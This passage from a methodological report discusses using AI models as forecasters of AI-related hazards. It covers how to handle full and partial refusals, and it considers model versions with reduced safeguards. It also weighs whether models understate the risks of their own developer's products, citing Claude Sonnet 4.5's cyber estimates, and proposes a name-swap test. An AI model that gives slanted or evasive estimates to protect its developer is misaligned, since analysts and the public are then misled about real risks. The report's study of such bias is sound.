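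Analysts should decide beforehand how to treat refusals and publish their number with the estimate. Rewording a question until the model answers is risky, because a softer wording may describe a milder hazard. A developer could supply a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as happened with some models in the laboratory trial. That version would need its own seed scores, since reducing safeguards might affect more than the model's willingness to answer. Partial refusals are harder to spot, because a model might answer every question but give vague or moderate numbers on the sensitive ones. For comparison, analysts should test it on harmless questions with the same structure and similar base rates.

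Conflicts of interest arise when the hazard is AI itself. Public bodies commonly require human panelists to declare their employers, grants and investments, and may exclude them from questions that affect those interests. An AI model holds no investments, but the company that trained it may profit if people believe its products are safe. The cyber risk models come close to this situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much harm criminals could do with the best current AI, and its own score on one of the two benchmarks defined "best current AI". Its risk estimates were lower than those of the human experts.

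This is weak evidence of bias. The human experts' counts may have been too high, and the researchers attribute the model's lower counts to its answers treating puzzle-solving skill as unlikely to be of much use in real attacks. Claude Opus 4.1, also made by Anthropic, gave much higher counts than the same experts, which is hard to reconcile with a simple tendency to play down risks from Anthropic's products.

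Bias of this kind is easier to test in a model than in a person. An analyst can describe an AI system, ask for the risk, and repeat the question with only the developer's name changed. Over enough repetitions, an unbiased model should give the same average answer for each name. Lorenz and Fritz's data would allow a cruder check, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both predicted results for agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the direction of any bias would be hard to interpret, because a high predicted score on a hacking benchmark makes a product look both more capable and more dangerous.

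Until analysts have run such tests on the version they are using, it is sensible to apply the rule for people to models too. The report should name the developer of every model on the panel, and the analyst should leave a model's estimates out of the pool when the question is about the risks of its own developer's products. For questions about AI in general, every available model has a developer with an interest in the answer, so excluding one company's model does not remove the conflict. The analyst can then leave all the models' estimates out of the pool and publish them beside the human panel's.
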